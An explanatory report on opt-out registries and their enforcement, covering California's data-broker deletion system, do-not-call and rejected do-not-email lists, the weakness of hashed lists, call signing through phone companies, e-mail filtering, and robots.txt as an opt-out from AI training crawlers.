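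In a September notice, *Accuracy of Data Broker Registration Information* (2026), CalPrivacy says it has seen brokers register with incorrect information, and that an honest mistake counts the same as a lie. On the registration form, brokers report what kinds of data they collect and whether they have passed data to foreign governments, police or developers of generative AI, among others. A false answer costs the broker $200 for each day the answer stays in the registry.

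A broker that fails to register also faces a fine of $200 a day, or $73,000 for a full year, plus the cost of the investigation. Registering costs $6,000 a year. Comparing only the $73,000 fine with the $6,000 fee, a broker would expect to save money by not registering if it thought its chance of being caught was below about 8%.

The fine for failing to delete is much larger, at $200 per request per day. Fenwick calculates that a broker that ignores 50,000 requests could owe $10 million a day, and the fine applies to unregistered brokers too. A broker that doesn't register now risks far more than the registration fine if investigators find it and it holds data on people who have signed up.

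Actual fines have been small so far. Privacy Rights Clearinghouse, an advocacy group that co-sponsored the Delete Act, lists fines of $56,600 for ROR Partners, $55,400 for Accurate Append and about $35,000 each for Growbots and UpLead in *Deletion obligations under DROP are here!* (2026). Background Alert agreed to shut down until the end of 2028. In August 2026 a Virginia broker, SalesIntel, agreed to pay $36,400, or $200 a day for 182 days (Law360's *Calif. Privacy Agency Keeps Regulatory Heat On Data Brokers*). All of these cases were about registration. An Iowa broker, LocateSmarter, settled in August over both failing to register and demanding unnecessary information from people opting out, according to Law360's *Calif. Agency Reveals 1st Privacy Action Against Data Broker*.

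The decisions listed in CalPrivacy's *Board decisions* run to 27 August 2026, before the first deadline for downloading requests had passed, so they don't show how the agency will use the larger fine. The advocacy group argues that the size of the fine will make brokers comply. That is likely for a registered broker that never downloads its lists, because the agency can see this from the broker's DROP account. It is much less certain for a broker that downloads them and falsely reports that it found nobody, or that takes only the e-mail list when half of its records have only a phone number. Someone would have to inspect the broker's database to detect this, and Californians generally can't sue brokers over deletion.

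Brokers are still easier to police than robocallers. They need paying customers, so they can't disappear completely, and most of those on the list have an American address. Only 25 of the 454 brokers in the first Irvine test were registered from abroad.

### Other states

Vermont, Texas and Oregon also require brokers to register, but none of them has a central deletion tool. Residents can use the lists to find brokers, but they must then send deletion requests to one company at a time or pay a service to do it.

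When He and colleagues collected the registries in 2024, they found 528 brokers in California, 481 in Vermont, 218 in Texas and 191 in Oregon. The four lists contained 764 different brokers, so at least 236 were registered in another state but not in California. Some of these may have had no data on Californians, but investigators could easily compare the lists to find companies that had skipped registration in one state, since each had already declared itself a broker in another.

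## Sharing a list without exposing the people on it

A company has to find out who is on an opt-out registry to obey it, and a dishonest company can find out the same way. Nearly 10,000 organisations can download numbers from the US do-not-call list, and more than 650 data brokers can download the codes that California's DROP makes from people's details. A registry can share the full list, answer queries about people a company already has on file, give out hashes, or use private matching, a cryptographic method that lets two parties compare lists without showing them to each other. All four methods tell a company which of its own records belong to registered people, but they differ in how much else it can learn.

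### Canada's cheap list

Canada opened its national do-not-call list on 30 September 2008 and sold the numbers online to telemarketers. Within months, the president of the Consumers' Association of Canada complained that $50 bought 600,000 Toronto entries, according to MobileSyrup's *Canada’s National-Do-Not-Call-List*. The Consumers Council of Canada also warned that unscrupulous telemarketers could add the numbers to their own databases (Daily Research News Online, 2009).

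Some people on the list said they were getting more calls than before. In June 2009 the CRTC's chair, Konrad von Finckenstein, called misuse of the list an "urban myth" and said the regulator had looked into the claims and found no evidence (Geist, 2009). He also said that the CRTC vigorously checked the list's buyers, and that he couldn't see why anyone would want to call people who had refused calls (MobileSyrup, 2009). That last argument is weak, because reluctant people can still be worth calling when calls are cheap, and a fraudster may value any number that somebody answers.

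The evidence doesn't show whether the list leaked. In the 2009 Canadian survey described earlier, 80% of registered people reported fewer calls and only 13% reported more. Cassels Brock's *Update On The CRTC’s National Do Not Call List* (2009), a law firm's briefing, attributes the increase in calls to US telemarketers with automatic diallers, who could have reached the same people without the list. Galexia thought somebody had probably sold the list to overseas telemarketers, but gave no source. Nobody compared registered people with similar people who hadn't registered.

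Galexia also reported that by September 2009 telemarketers had to submit their own numbers and drop any that matched. But Canada still shares the full list. According to CRTC's *Telemarketer FAQs*, a company can either check up to 100 numbers at a time for 50 cents each or download every registered number in an area code for $290 a month. A year's access to all area codes costs $62,166. New subscribers must also match an entry in Dun & Bradstreet's business database.

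In 2009, $50 bought 600,000 numbers, but it now pays for checking only 100. Canada has made the full list more expensive and its buyers easier to identify. But a company that needs to check more than 580 numbers in one area code in a month still saves money by downloading all of that area code's numbers, and most telemarketers call far more people than that.

### The do-not-e-mail list that the FTC rejected

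In December 2003, soon after the US phone registry opened, Congress asked the FTC for a plan to do the same for e-mail. The agency interviewed more than 80 people from 56 organisations, demanded data from seven large internet providers and hired three computer scientists. In June 2004 it advised against a registry in the FTC's *National Do Not Email Registry* (2004). Ten of the companies that answered its call for ideas had proposed a registry, using one of three models:

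1. **Individual addresses.** People would register their e-mail addresses, as they do phone numbers. Marketers would download the list or send their own lists to the FTC for cleaning.
2. **Domains.** A domain is the part of an address after the @ sign. An internet provider could refuse spam on behalf of everyone who uses its domain.
3. **A forwarding service.** Marketers would give their messages and mailing lists to an approved company, which would send the messages only to unregistered addresses.

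The FTC (2004) predicted that a list of addresses would probably increase spam, a list of domains would have no effect on it, and a forwarding service could have a "devastating impact" on the e-mail system.

The FTC's main objection to listing addresses was that spammers would use the list as a directory. Phone companies publish numbers, and a machine can find unlisted ones by dialling in sequence, but no equivalent directory of e-mail addresses existed. Spammers could guess at addresses, but most guesses bounced, and internet providers blocked senders with many undeliverable messages. Marketers could therefore pay 10 to 40 cents to use a confirmed address once, while unverified addresses sold for fractions of a cent. The FTC calculated that a registry of 300 million addresses would fetch $3 million even at a cent each. Consumers Union, which publishes *Consumer Reports*, said it would tell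 all 42 million subscribers not to join a list that marketers could download.

The National Consumers League disagreed, expecting spammers to leave registered people alone because they were unlikely to buy anything and misuse would carry heavy penalties. That reasoning applies better to post than to e-mail, where messages are nearly free and the authorities seldom find the sender. One internet provider collected more than 45 million spam messages in 2003 and could link only about 2.6 million to anyone. It gathered enough information to sue or warn 91 parties, which took an average of 133 hours each.

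The Electronic Privacy Information Center, an advocacy group, favoured listing domains instead of individual addresses (*Comments of The Electronic Privacy Information Center*, 2004). Domain names are already public, so such a list exposes nobody. The FTC accepted that point but saw no way to enforce the list. A domain list also applies one choice to everyone at a provider, and letting individuals override it would put individual addresses back on the registry.

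The FTC would reconsider a do-not-e-mail registry only after e-mail had authentication, a way to prove which domain a message came from. It planned to let the industry develop a standard, and to consider imposing one if the industry failed. After that, the FTC would consider proposing a registry only if spam remained a serious problem, a registry could reduce it significantly, and new technology had removed the privacy risks. E-mail providers later adopted authentication, but no federal registry followed.

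The FTC said the phone list succeeded because callers could be identified. Phone companies billed the caller, so their records showed who had called, and only the most sophisticated telemarketers could fake caller ID without their phone company's help. Cheap spoofing has since removed much of that advantage, so the phone list now shares part of the weakness for which the FTC rejected an e-mail list.

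### Comparing a list before and after cleaning

A registry can keep its list secret and clean marketers' lists for them, but a marketer can work out who was removed by comparing his list before and after. Suppose a spammer guesses a million addresses, of which 10,000 exist and 4,000 are on the registry. If he mails all of them, 99% of the messages bounce and internet providers block him. If he submits them for cleaning, he gets 996,000 back. The 4,000 missing addresses belong to real people, and he can mail them without any bounces. By submitting more lists, he could rebuild much of the registry. To the FTC, he would look like an honest marketer who had bought a poor list.

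Hashing the lists before comparing them doesn't stop a spammer from learning which of his addresses are registered, because he knows which address produced each hash. Edward Felten, one of the FTC's three experts, concluded that a hashed list is roughly as secure as a service that lets senders check whether an address is registered.

In 2005 the company Blue Security built a private version of the list that the FTC had rejected. Its members installed Blue Frog, software that sent automatic complaints to spammers. To stop the complaints, spammers could download a free program that compared hashes to find and remove members from their mailing lists. By May 2006 the registry held 450,000 addresses, and one spammer had identified members and was threatening to send them 20 to 40 times as much spam as usual, according to Redmond Channel Partner's *Spammer Targets Blue Frog Anti-Spam List*. John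 Levine, who co-wrote a book on fighting spam, said he was surprised only that this hadn't happened sooner.

Blue Security's chief executive replied that a spammer must already have an address to learn that it is on the list. That is true, so the comparison doesn't reveal new addresses. But it also showed the spammer that somebody used the address and had joined a campaign against him, which was enough for him to single out members for threats.

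Blue Security had tried to prevent this with "blurry hashing", which makes the program flag some addresses that aren't on the registry. In *Blue Frog and the blurry hash*, McWilliams (2005) tested the program with misspelled addresses that didn't exist, and it marked several as protected. The company put the rate of false matches at one in 5,000, while his tests suggested about one in 1,000.

False matches at that higher rate would hide members from someone who is guessing addresses but not from someone with a good mailing list. Suppose a spammer submits 10 million guesses, 1,000 of which belong to members. The program flags those 1,000 and about 10,000 others, so only 9% of the flagged addresses belong to members. If he instead submits 10 million real addresses, including 45,000 members, the program flags those 45,000 and about 10,000 others, and 82% of the flagged addresses belong to members.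 That is accurate enough for a spammer who only wants to intimidate members, even though about a fifth of his threats would go to strangers.

### Ten seconds for every phone number

Hashing protects phone numbers even less, because there are so few of them. CalPrivacy's *DROP Technical and API Reference Documentation* (2026) shows how a broker prepares a phone number. The broker keeps only the last ten digits, so +1(415)555-9317 becomes 4155559317, then applies SHA-256, a standard public hash function, to get a 44-character code beginning "vGM7y5n+".

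Someone can recover every phone number on a hashed list by hashing all possible numbers and looking for matches. Ten digits allow only 10 billion values, and a good graphics card can test more than a billion a second, so trying them all takes less than ten seconds.

The other identifiers on DROP's lists vary a lot in how well hashing protects them. The times below assume the same speed.

| Hashed identifier | Values to try | Time |
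|---|---|---|
| Phone number | 10 billion | 10 seconds |
| Name, birth date and ZIP code, if the name is known | About 225 million | Under a second |
| Connected TV ID of eight characters, the shortest allowed | 2.8 trillion | 47 minutes |
| E-mail address | As many as the attacker has collected or guessed | 10 seconds for 10 billion |
| Mobile advertising ID | 3.4 × 10³⁸ | About 10²² years |

The second row is the most worrying. A hundred years contain about 36,500 birth dates, and California's ZIP codes lie between 90001 and 96162, so a broker that knows a woman's name has at most 36,500 × 6,162, or about 225 million, combinations to try. A match would give the broker her birth date and ZIP code.

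During the drafting of DROP's rules, a commenter objected that including birth dates might expose more personal information than people expected. The California Privacy Protection Agency replied in *FSOR Appendix A* that brokers get only hashed versions of the kinds of data they already collect. This limit protects people less than it seems to, because a broker that has some people's birth dates may not have a particular person's. Brokers also choose which lists they receive, so the limit depends partly on their honesty.

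The California Privacy Protection Agency's regulations for DROP, *Data Broker Registration and Accessible Deletion Mechanism*, forbid brokers from selling the codes or using them for anything except complying with the law. But brokers must keep checking new data against the codes, so hundreds of companies hold copies, and a thief who steals one could run the same ten-second search.

Adding a secret key to each number before hashing would stop a thief who had the codes but not the key, but it wouldn't stop a dishonest broker, because brokers would need the key to hash their own records. DROP's published recipe has no such key, and the steps in CalPrivacy's *Getting ready for deletion request processing* (2026), a presentation for brokers, don't mention one either.

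A leak of phone numbers alone would do modest harm, since robocallers can already dial numbers at random. Still, a hashed list isn't necessarily anonymous.

### Private matching

Private matching can stop a company from testing guesses on its own computers. In one common version, the registry picks a secret number *a* and the company picks a secret number *b*. Both use the same hash function *h* to turn each phone number into a large number. They do the arithmetic on remainders after division by a huge prime. Raising a number to a power is easy in this arithmetic, but working out the power from the result is practically impossible.

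1. The company computes *h(y)ᵇ* for each phone number *y* in its records and sends the results to the registry.
2. The registry raises each result to the power *a* and returns *h(y)ᵇᵃ* in the same order.
3. The registry also sends *h(x)ᵃ* for every number *x* on its list, in random order.
4. The company raises those to the power *b*, which gives *h(x)ᵃᵇ*. The order of the powers makes no difference, so the two results are equal whenever *x* and *y* are the same number.

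The company learns which of its own records are on the list but can't read the rest of the list. The registry learns how many records the company submitted but not what they were. Ordinary cleaning would require the company to show its records to the registry, which honest companies have good reason to avoid.

Only the registry knows *a*, so the company would have to send it all 10 billion phone numbers to try them. The registry could refuse, or ask why a firm with two million customers needs 10 billion checks. Under DROP, there is no chance to do this once a broker has downloaded the codes.

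But private matching still reveals the matches, because the company must know whom not to contact. A representative of e-mail service providers told the FTC that there was no technical way around this: "you have to tell me who not to mail it to."

### What vetting, fees, limits and decoys fail to stop

Vetting buyers keeps out people who won't give a business name and address, but it doesn't reveal what a genuine business intends to do with the list. A large registry has to trust many businesses. If each of the 9,725 organisations that used the US list in 2025 had an independent one-in-10,000 chance of leaking it that year, the chance of at least one leak would be 1 − 0.9999⁹⁷²⁵, or about 62%. Canada registered 18,603 telemarketers and their clients in its list's first ten years, according to CRTC's *The National Do Not Call List’s (DNCL) 10-Year Anniversary*, though not all of them needed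 access to the list.

A fee deters only buyers who value the list at less than the price. DROP's annual fee of $6,000 came to about a cent for each of the 550,000 people who had signed up by October 2026, and the cost per person falls as more people join. A business that starts operating as a data broker late in the year pays much less for its first access, $500 in December. Raising the price would deter some misuse, but it would also give small honest firms a reason to skip the registry.

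A query limit makes it harder to copy the whole registry, but it has to be high enough for honest users. A firm with five million customers needs five million checks, and a dishonest firm with the same allowance can use it to guess entries. Several firms with one owner can also divide the guesses among themselves.

Registries can also plant decoys, which are addresses or numbers that nobody uses, and watch for messages to them. The FTC thought decoys were of little use for e-mail. A spammer who submits his own list for cleaning wouldn't include a secret address, so the decoy wouldn't be among those removed. If somebody stole the full list, a message to a decoy would reveal the theft only after the addresses were in circulation.

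On phone lists, a call to a decoy doesn't prove a leak, because robocallers dial unused numbers anyway. Unused US numbers in the phone honeypot described earlier received hundreds of calls each. The registry would need to compare calls to two groups of unused numbers, one on the list and one off it. If the listed numbers got clearly more calls, the list would be the likely cause. Canada could have settled its argument this way in 2009. Giving every subscriber a different set of decoys would also show whose copy had leaked, even if the callers hid their identities.

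Of the designs the FTC considered for individual addresses, only the forwarding service would have kept marketers from learning which addresses were registered. Marketers would have sent their messages to the service, which would have skipped registered recipients without identifying them. The FTC objected that this would be hard to enforce and would disrupt ordinary e-mail. A data-broker registry can't work this way, because the broker has to know whose records to delete. The approach is more practical for phone calls, which already pass through a company that could block them without giving the caller a list.

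## Enforcing through phone companies and e-mail providers instead of senders

Regulators can find phone companies far more easily than robocallers. Phone companies and e-mail providers are gatekeepers, meaning intermediaries through which an activity must pass. The United States had 471 million phone lines and mobile subscriptions in June 2024, but only 10,872 phone companies had filings in the government's robocall database in April 2026, according to the FCC's *Call Authentication Trust Anchor* (2026), a proposal for stricter rules.

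Illegal calls seem concentrated in even fewer companies. ZipDX, a conference-call company that also analyses robocalls, told the FCC that 25 carriers accounted for 80% of the illegal calls it had examined and 45 for 90%. One firm's sample may not represent the country, but if the figures are roughly right, a regulator could reach most illegal calls by watching a few dozen companies.

### How a phone company signs a call

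To make spoofing harder, most large US phone companies had to adopt STIR/SHAKEN by June 2021. It is a set of standards for attaching a digital signature to a call. Suppose a dentist's office calls a patient:

1. The office's phone company writes a short record containing the calling number and a grade from A to C, and signs it with a secret key.
2. It attaches the signed record to the message that sets up the call, with a link to the public key that anyone can use to check the signature.
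3. Other phone companies along the route pass the record on.
4. The patient's phone company checks the signature. If somebody has changed the number on the way, the check fails.
5. The patient's phone company uses the result to help decide whether to connect the call, label it as suspicious or block it.

The grade shows how much the signing company says it knows about the caller. An A means the company knows its customer and knows that the customer has the right to use the number. A B means it knows the customer but can't confirm the right to the number. A C means it can vouch for neither, which is common for calls from abroad.

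A phone company needs a token from the system's administrator to get the certificate it uses to sign calls. Certificates expire, so the company has to keep presenting a valid token.

A valid signature proves which phone company vouched for the call and that nobody altered the number afterwards, but not that the call is legal or wanted. A scammer who rents a real number from a careless phone company can get an A rating. Displaying a number other than the calling line's doesn't prove bad intent either, since a business may lawfully display its main number when it calls from another line.

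In TransNexus' *STIR/SHAKEN statistics from August 2026* (2026), a monthly report from a company that sells robocall-prevention software, robocalls made up 1.6% of A-grade calls, 3.8% of B-grade calls and 7.8% of C-grade calls, against 3.2% of all calls. A call with an A was half as likely as the average call to be a robocall. But the ten signing companies with the highest share of robocalls gave an A to 71% of the calls they signed. Those companies were either failing to check their customers or giving out grades they knew to be false.

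### Where the signature gets lost

STIR/SHAKEN works only on networks that carry calls as internet data. If any company on the route uses older equipment, the signature is "washed off", as the FTC puts it, and the call arrives unsigned, even if every other company followed the standard.

In July 2025 only 38.2% of calls still had a signature when they arrived, and the share had been falling since October 2024, according to TransNexus' *STIR/SHAKEN statistics from July 2025* (2025). By August 2026 it had risen to 54.8%, the highest TransNexus had recorded. Both figures come from the few hundred phone companies that use its software, so the national share could differ.

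Part of the rise is probably due to a rule the FCC adopted in 2024, which requires phone companies to sign calls with their own certificates instead of using another company's. More than 550 companies joined the system in 2025, most of them between June and September, according to STI-GA (2026), the industry body that governs it.

Large carriers sign calls far more reliably than small ones. TNS (2025), a company that analyses calls for carriers, found that 84% of calls between the biggest US carriers had a verified signature in the first half of 2025, compared with 21% for smaller carriers. It also found that robocallers were exploiting smaller carriers with older networks.

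Some signing companies may also be removing signatures on purpose. In *STIR/SHAKEN statistics from October 2025* (2025), TransNexus said it suspected some of them of routing calls over older links to hide who had signed them. It offered no proof, but a company that profits from illegal calls has an obvious reason to remove its name from them.

The FCC proposed in April 2025 to require some form of authentication on older networks (FCC (2025)), and in May 2026 to forbid phone companies from accepting unsigned internet calls. Those rules would leave the older links in place. INCOMPAS and CCA (2025), two trade associations of competing carriers, argued that missing internet connections between phone companies undermine the whole system.

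### Blocking impossible numbers and tracing calls

Phone companies can block some spoofed calls without any signature, because nobody can legitimately call from the number displayed. A do-not-originate list contains numbers that are unused, unallocated or invalid. It can also include numbers that only receive calls, such as those of government helplines. An FCC order of February 2025 requires every phone company on a call's route to block calls that display a number on a reasonable do-not-originate list.

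A do-not-originate list is a small registry that avoids two weaknesses of a do-not-call list. Phone companies check it, so it doesn't depend on the caller's cooperation, and the phone companies don't have to work out whether an exemption applies. But a caller can evade it by displaying a number that belongs to somebody.

When an illegal call gets through, investigators can trace it. The recipient's phone company looks up which company handed it the call, that company does the same, and so on until they reach the one that accepted the call from the caller. A private body, the Industry Traceback Group, runs these searches under FCC oversight. A signature can shorten the search to one step, since it names the company that signed the call.

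Tracing illegal calls only helps if phone companies then stop doing business with the offender. The National Consumer Law Center told the FCC that repeated tracebacks had identified a company called SK Teleco as a source of scam robocalls, and that other phone companies knew this but kept carrying its calls. Phone companies earn money from the volume of calls they carry, so they lose revenue when they refuse a bad customer. The FCC currently requires them to take reasonable steps against upstream companies that send a "high volume" of illegal traffic. Its 2026 proposal would remove that threshold and require them to check, among other things, who owns the upstream company and whether regulators have investigated it.

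### Cutting off phone companies

The FCC's strongest tool is its Robocall Mitigation Database. Every phone company must file its plan for preventing illegal calls there, and other companies must refuse calls from any company that isn't listed. Removal therefore cuts a company off from the US phone network. In August and September 2025 the FCC removed more than 1,300 companies for failing to keep accurate filings.

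That number probably overstates the effect on robocalls. In December 2024, the FCC listed more than 2,000 deficient filings for removal. STI-GA found 52 possible matches with companies that sign calls, and by the end of 2025 only seven companies had lost their tokens after their filings were deleted. Some of the others had a second filing under an affiliate's name, and some quickly filed again. Most of the listed companies had no token, so many may have been carrying few calls or none.

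If 25 carriers handle most illegal calls, removing the right carriers matters far more than removing many. State attorneys general reported that one provider routed 17.3 million calls in a single day (Megaw (2026), in *Oregon Pushes Robocall Crackdown After Americans Got 29.6 Billion Scam Calls*).

The FTC has also sent warning letters to internet-calling providers that carry illegal calls, and has sued some of them. In March 2024 a federal district judge dismissed one of these lawsuits, finding the provider immune under Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, which generally protects online services from liability for what other people say through them. Other district courts don't have to follow that ruling, but if they do, the FTC will find it much harder to hold phone companies liable for their customers' calls. The ruling probably doesn't affect the FCC's power to remove a company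 from the database, because that power has a separate legal basis.

Officials have since focused on who may obtain phone numbers, because a caller with real numbers doesn't need to spoof. Some internet-calling companies get numbers directly from the national administrator instead of from another phone company. In December 2025 the FCC applied its robocall and national-security certification rules to companies that already had this direct access, after finding that robocallers had used such companies to get around its other protections (FCC (2025)).

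On 19 November 2026 the FCC barred China Mobile, China Telecom and China Unicom from direct access to US phone numbers (Mack, 2026, *FCC bans Chinese firms from direct access to US phone numbers*). It also adopted stricter authorisation for internet-calling companies that have or want direct access (Telecompaper, *FCC adopts new robocall rules; allows prisons to jam mobile phones*). The ban will do little by itself, because robocallers can rent numbers from many other companies. Stricter checks on all companies with direct access could do more, provided that somebody verifies what the companies certify.

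In September 2026 a coalition of attorneys general asked the FCC to make phone companies vet the firms they do business with (Nguyen, *Attorney General Rayfield Pushes FCC to Stop Phone Companies*, 2026). In November, 49 attorneys general asked it to check every filing in its Robocall Mitigation Database before letting a company send calls, to require answers to traceback requests within 24 hours, and to publish the old filings of removed companies (Illinois Attorney General, *Attorney General Raoul Pushes Federal Government to Improve Robocall Mitigation Database*, 2026).

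Publishing old filings would cost little and make it easier to spot an owner who returns under a new name. Enforcement is slow without such measures. The attorneys general's task force sent warning letters to 37 small phone companies in 2025, but it was late October 2026 before the FCC ordered six of them to fix their problems or risk losing access to the network.

### How robocallers adapted

The clearest early success was at the seven largest carriers. Their share of unwanted robocalls fell from 8% in the first half of 2022 to 2% a year later, according to TNS's *Mind the STIR/SHAKEN Gap*. TNS credits STIR/SHAKEN for the drop. But 92% of unwanted robocalls came from other carriers to begin with, so even if the calls that left the big carriers had stopped altogether, the total would have fallen by only about 6%. Annual estimates of all robocalls stayed at around 50 billion, which suggests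 that many callers moved to other carriers.

Callers moved to smaller carriers and older networks and started using real numbers. Rotating through thousands of rented numbers ("snowshoeing," described earlier) defeats a check that only verifies that a number is genuine. They also use SIM boxes, devices full of mobile SIM cards that make bulk internet calls look like ordinary mobile calls.

The FTC attributes the fall in complaints since 2017 partly to its action against internet-calling companies. But complaints are a poor guide to the number of calls, and the FTC had no comparison group.

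Call-blocking software on people's phones has grown alongside these measures. One app, Nomorobo, came out of a $50,000 contest that the FTC held in 2012, and its maker reports that it has blocked nearly 4.1 billion calls. Nobody has published a randomised test of how phone-company blocking affects the people who have it, like the one Ipsos MORI did for the British do-not-call list. A phone company could easily run one by switching its filter on for a random half of its customers.

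Calling can also stay profitable when many calls are blocked. In the earlier example, a recorded message costs one cent and brings in 20 cents. If the caller pays for every attempt, a filter has to stop more than 95% of calls to make calling unprofitable. If blocked calls are free, as unanswered calls often are, the caller can make up for them by dialling more numbers. A filter can therefore protect its users without giving callers a reason to stop.

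### Filters in Italy and France

Italy chose a simpler check that doesn't require a signature or a judgement about the caller. Since August 2025 its phone companies have had to block calls from abroad that display an Italian landline number, because a landline can't be abroad. In November 2025 Italy extended the rule to Italian mobile numbers, except when the customer is travelling abroad, which the mobile company can check.

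The 7.5 million calls a day that Italian companies were rejecting come to nearly four a month for each person in the country. Those are attempted calls, and some callers will have tried again with a different number, so people were probably spared fewer calls than that. Callers can still display a foreign number or rent an Italian one from a company inside the country.

France went further, and since October 2024 has required its phone companies to cut off calls whose numbers they cannot authenticate. The government's complaint website was still receiving many complaints about unwanted sales calls in 2026. A French telemarketer calling from its own number passes the check, so authentication can't replace a rule about who may call whom.

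### E-mail without a registry

E-mail is the best available test of doing without a registry. When the FTC rejected a do-not-e-mail list in 2004, it wanted authentication first. The industry then adopted three standards. With SPF, a domain's owner publishes a list of the servers that may send its mail. With DKIM, the sending server signs each message. With DMARC, introduced in 2012, the domain's owner tells receiving providers what to do with mail that fails those checks.

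Filters were already blocking much of the spam sent to e-mail users before authentication was widespread. In 2005 FTC staff posted new e-mail addresses on public websites and counted the spam that reached them over five weeks. Accounts at two free webmail services with filters received about 86% and 95% less spam than accounts at a provider without one. The test was small, but it had a comparison group that was treated the same way apart from the filter, which most claims about registries lack.

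Google said in 2023 that Gmail stopped more than 99.9% of spam, phishing and malicious software. The exact percentage is somewhat doubtful because Google can't count spam that neither it nor its users recognised, but few Gmail users would dispute that most spam never reaches their inbox.

Authentication by itself stops only people who pretend to be someone else. A spammer can still register a new domain and sign his mail correctly. Authentication is mainly useful because it lets filters reliably track each domain's record. If a domain's mail has drawn complaints for a month, the provider can reject the next batch, and nobody can ruin an honest domain's reputation by forging its name.

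In February 2024 Google and Yahoo began requiring bulk senders to authenticate their messages, offer one-click unsubscribing and keep spam complaints low. Google later reported that Gmail users received 65% fewer unauthenticated messages that year. That figure measures compliance with the authentication rule, and not all of the missing messages were spam.

The FTC's expectation that a registry might prove unnecessary has held up fairly well, since people now see so much less spam that there is little demand for one. The amount sent has not fallen in the same way. Security companies still classify nearly half of all e-mail as spam, as one would expect when a message costs almost nothing to send and filters don't raise that cost.

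Phone calls are harder to filter than e-mail. An e-mail provider can take a few seconds to read the whole message and put doubtful mail in a junk folder, where the person can still find it. A phone company must decide whether to block a call before anyone has spoken, and a person may never learn about a call it blocked by mistake. A handful of e-mail providers also handle a large share of the world's mail, while a phone call may pass through several small companies that earn money by carrying it. Phone filters will probably improve, but there is little reason to expect them to match Gmail's results.

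### What gatekeeping costs

Strict filters block lawful calls. If phone companies had blocked every C-grade call in August 2026, they would have stopped about 12 other calls for each robocall. If they had blocked every unsigned call, they would have stopped 45% of all calls, including many lawful ones from people whose phone companies had old equipment.

To limit the most dangerous blocking mistakes, the FCC requires phone companies to make all reasonable efforts not to block calls from emergency call centres. They may never block a call to 911 unless they know without doubt that it is unlawful. A clinic whose appointment reminders are blocked has much less protection.

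Gatekeeping also gives private companies power over who can communicate. STI-GA, which the phone industry funds and runs, sets the conditions for signing calls. Its chair and vice-chair in 2025 came from the cable company Charter and from Microsoft. That year the administrator revoked 99 tokens for unpaid fees, 99 for missing financial data, and seven after deletions from the FCC's database. It later restored 60 of the 198 revoked over fees or financial data. The fees are modest, from $450 to $97,500 a year, and industry control lets the system change quickly. But a company can lose its token more easily for late paperwork than for carrying scam calls, because a missed payment needs no investigation.

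E-mail providers have even more discretion. A small charity whose newsletters go to junk folders can't make the provider deliver them to inboxes, and the provider might not explain its decision, partly because spammers would use the explanation to get past its filters.

The main weakness of enforcing through phone companies is still that some don't cooperate. A company that makes its money from illegal calls will sign them with A-level attestation, answer tracebacks late and return under a new name after removal. Authorities can at least punish the next company in the call path for accepting those calls, which is the purpose of the 2026 proposals on vetting.

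### What a registry adds once gatekeepers filter

Call filters detect signs that a call is illegal or that most people would not want it. A legitimate insurance company that makes a modest number of calls from its own number with a valid signature shows no such signs. The company needs the registry to know that a particular person doesn't want its calls.

In the earlier example, the woman got 80 calls a month from callers who obey the list and 20 from callers who ignore it. Suppose her phone company's filter stops 60% of the calls from those who ignore the list and none of the others, and that nobody on the list gets exempt calls.

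| Protection | Calls a month | If the callers who ignore the list make five times as many calls |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 180 |
| Registry only | 20 | 100 |
| Filter only | 88 | 120 |
| Both | 8 | 40 |

The registry stops more calls than the filter when most callers obey the law. As more callers break the law, the filter becomes more important, but the woman still needs the registry to stop the 80 lawful calls.

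A registry also helps filters work. Several call-analytics firms told the FTC that its daily release of complaint data had helped them identify abusive and fraudulent calls. Much of that data comes from people who complain because they are on the list and expected the calls to stop. The reported number may be spoofed, so a filter that relied only on complaints could block the number's real owner. Combining complaints with signatures reduces that risk.

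Phone companies could in theory check the registry and block sales calls to everyone on it. They would first have to know that a call was a sales call and that the person being called hadn't bought anything from the caller in the past 18 months. The digital signature attached to a call contains neither fact. A seller can apply exemptions using its own customer records, but a phone company would find this almost impossible in the seconds before the phone rings. A registry enforced by intermediaries therefore needs far simpler rules than one meant for senders.

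Under the one-click unsubscribe rule, Google and Yahoo make bulk senders offer an easy way to refuse marketing, and complaints count against senders who ignore it. The providers don't keep a central list of people who refuse marketing, so people opt out one sender at a time. This suits someone who wants some newsletters and not others, but a person who wants no marketing from anyone still has to refuse each new sender, which a central registry would make unnecessary.

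## What opt-outs from AI systems have achieved so far

A person who wants to stay out of AI systems may be refusing any of three uses. If a violinist posts videos of her concerts, a developer can train a model on them, and a stranger can use a video tool to make a digital replica of her advertising a diet pill. A chatbot's answer to a question about her can also confuse her with a woman who has a criminal record.

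A person would have to refuse each use of her identity at a different time. Training happens months before the public gets the model, and the developer chooses the material. A replica appears only when a user asks for one. A chatbot's false paragraph about her may come from training or from a web page the chatbot fetched a second earlier. Of the three uses, only training has long had a widely used opt-out signal, and that signal works for websites rather than for people.

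### Robots.txt

Robots.txt is a plain text file that a website's owner puts at a fixed address on the site. It dates from 1994, when owners wanted to keep search robots from overloading their servers. Each entry names a crawler and lists the parts of the site it should avoid. An owner who writes "User-agent: GPTBot" with "Disallow: /" underneath is asking OpenAI's training crawler to stay away from every page. The request works only if the crawler's operator programs it to read the file and skip those pages, much as a do-not-call list works only if telemarketers remove registered numbers from their calling lists.

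The violinist can write such a file for her own website but not for the concert hall's or a newspaper's, and a crawler's operator couldn't learn from their files that she objects.

Site owners quickly began using robots.txt to restrict AI crawlers. *terms.txt* (2026), which proposes a stronger protocol, cites an audit of the websites behind widely used training collections. Between April 2023 and April 2024, the share of text in those collections under such restrictions rose from almost nothing to more than 5%. For the most actively maintained sites, it rose to more than a quarter.

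Many owners of sites that refuse AI crawlers may never have thought about AI. Zyte's *State of Web Access 2026* (2026), from a company that sells web-scraping tools, found that 12.7% of sites refuse an AI crawler by name and another 27.2% refuse all bots. So about two thirds of the refusals come from a general rule against bots. Only 1.8% of sites explicitly welcome AI crawlers.

The file is also too crude to express what site owners now want. *terms.txt* points out that owners who react to commercial training crawlers often shut out archives and researchers too. Cloudflare, which carries and protects traffic for a large share of the web, has added a line where owners can state separate preferences for search, AI answers and AI training, according to *AI Crawler Access for AEO and GEO* (2026). Adoption of an earlier signal, a "NoAI" label, stayed low, according to research summarised in *Is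 Misinformation More Open?* (2025).

### How often AI bots follow it

Researchers have tested compliance by putting controlled robots.txt files on their own servers and watching what visiting bots did. In one experiment with three versions of the file, bots complied less as the rules got stricter. Bots that gather data for search-engine marketing complied most, and AI scrapers and assistants fell in the middle. Some apparent violations came from impostors using a reputable bot's name, so someone reading the logs could blame the wrong company, as can happen with spoofed phone numbers.

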